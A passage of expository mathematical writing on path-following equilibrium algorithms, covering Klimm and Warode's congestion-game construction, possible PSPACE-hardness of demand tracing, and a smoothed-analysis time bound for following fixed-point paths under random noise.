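Klimm and Warode's algorithm shows that polynomial memory is enough to find the equilibrium that a path from the empty network reaches. Their hardness proof concerns finding any equilibrium, and nobody seems to have proved that finding this particular one is PSPACE-hard. Goldberg suggests that for every PPAD-complete problem, computing the solutions that a path-following algorithm finds may be PSPACE-complete. This would cover demand tracing, but it is unproved.

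There is a good reason to expect the same result, though. In Klimm and Warode's grid network, the flow through row r represents the probability that player 1 plays that row. Suppose we add a small fixed toll b_r to each row. If both players' demands are scaled by λ, the marginal cost of row r divided by λ is

1 − p_r + 2k_r·y_r/T + b_r/λ.

Here p_r is the expected payoff of row r, and y_r is the share of player 1's flow that uses it. The term with T is the small error from the player's own congestion. At low demand, the toll dominates and player 1 uses the row with the lowest toll. As demand grows, the toll matters less compared with congestion. Raising demand in this network therefore has almost the same effect as lowering a bonus in a matrix game, which is how Goldberg and colleagues trace their path.

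To turn this into a proof, one would still have to show that the congestion error and the remaining tolls don't lead the path to a different endpoint.

### Paths in games with random noise

The worst-case constructions depend on precise details, which small random changes might destroy. Smoothed analysis studies this possibility by letting an adversary choose the problem and then adding a little random noise to it. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (Attias, Dagan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to prove the first explicit time bound for following a path of fixed points of general smooth functions.

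They consider a smooth function F on the unit ball in n dimensions. One way to add the noise is to replace F(x) by

F(x) + Dx + e,

where the matrix D and the vector e have small independent random entries. More generally, they assume that the value of the function at any point, together with its rate of change in any direction, isn't too concentrated around particular numbers.

Under these assumptions, the predictor–corrector method finds a point that F moves by at most ε. With probability at least 1 − p, it takes time

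2^O(n) · poly(1/p)/ε,

if bounds on the function, its derivatives and the concentration of the noise stay constant. The exponent O(n) means at most a constant times n.

The proof has to show that the path has a clear direction everywhere and isn't too long. The path is the solution set of n equations in n + 1 unknowns. Its direction is unclear only where the matrix of derivatives loses rank, which adds two conditions. Such a point would have to satisfy n + 2 conditions with only n + 1 unknowns, so with random noise it is unlikely to exist.

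To bound the length, Attias and colleagues divide the space into cells of width δ. Ignoring factors of the form Cⁿ, there are about 1/δ^(n+1) cells, and the noise gives each a probability of about δⁿ of containing part of the path, so we expect about 1/δ cells to contain part of it. Since the path can't bend too sharply or come too close to itself, each of these cells contains at most about δ of its length. The expected total length is therefore at most Cⁿ for some constant C.

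This doesn't contradict PPAD-hardness, because the time is still exponential in n. Attias and colleagues also use a construction by Rubinstein to show that, even with noise, any method that only evaluates the function needs at least 2^(cn) evaluations in the worst case, for some constant c > 0.

The bound is also compatible with the PSPACE result, although that proof uses only three dimensions. The proof builds tubes from cubes of width 2⁻ⁿ, where n is now the number of bits that describe a state, and its function moves points by only about 2⁻²ⁿ. Noise of ordinary size would destroy this structure, and with noise small enough to preserve it, the bound becomes exponential in n.

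For games, Attias and colleagues get their best results with a different method, which guesses the support and searches increasingly fine grids. If noise adds a random cost to every action and the number of players is constant, this method needs 2^O(n)·log(1/ε) evaluations of the players' payoffs in expectation, where n is now the number of actions per player.

The known hardness results for noisy games instead concern noise that changes every entry of the payoff table independently. Chen, Deng and Teng showed in 2006 that two-player games remain PPAD-hard under small noise of this kind, and a 2020 result uses randomised reductions to extend this to noise of constant size. Independent changes to the entries partly cancel out when a player faces a mixed strategy. For two-player games, the bound of Attias and colleagues then grows to about n^O(n), which is worse than trying every support.

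The theorem about paths requires a smooth function, so it doesn't cover the Lemke–Howson algorithm or demand tracing, whose paths have a kink wherever the support changes.
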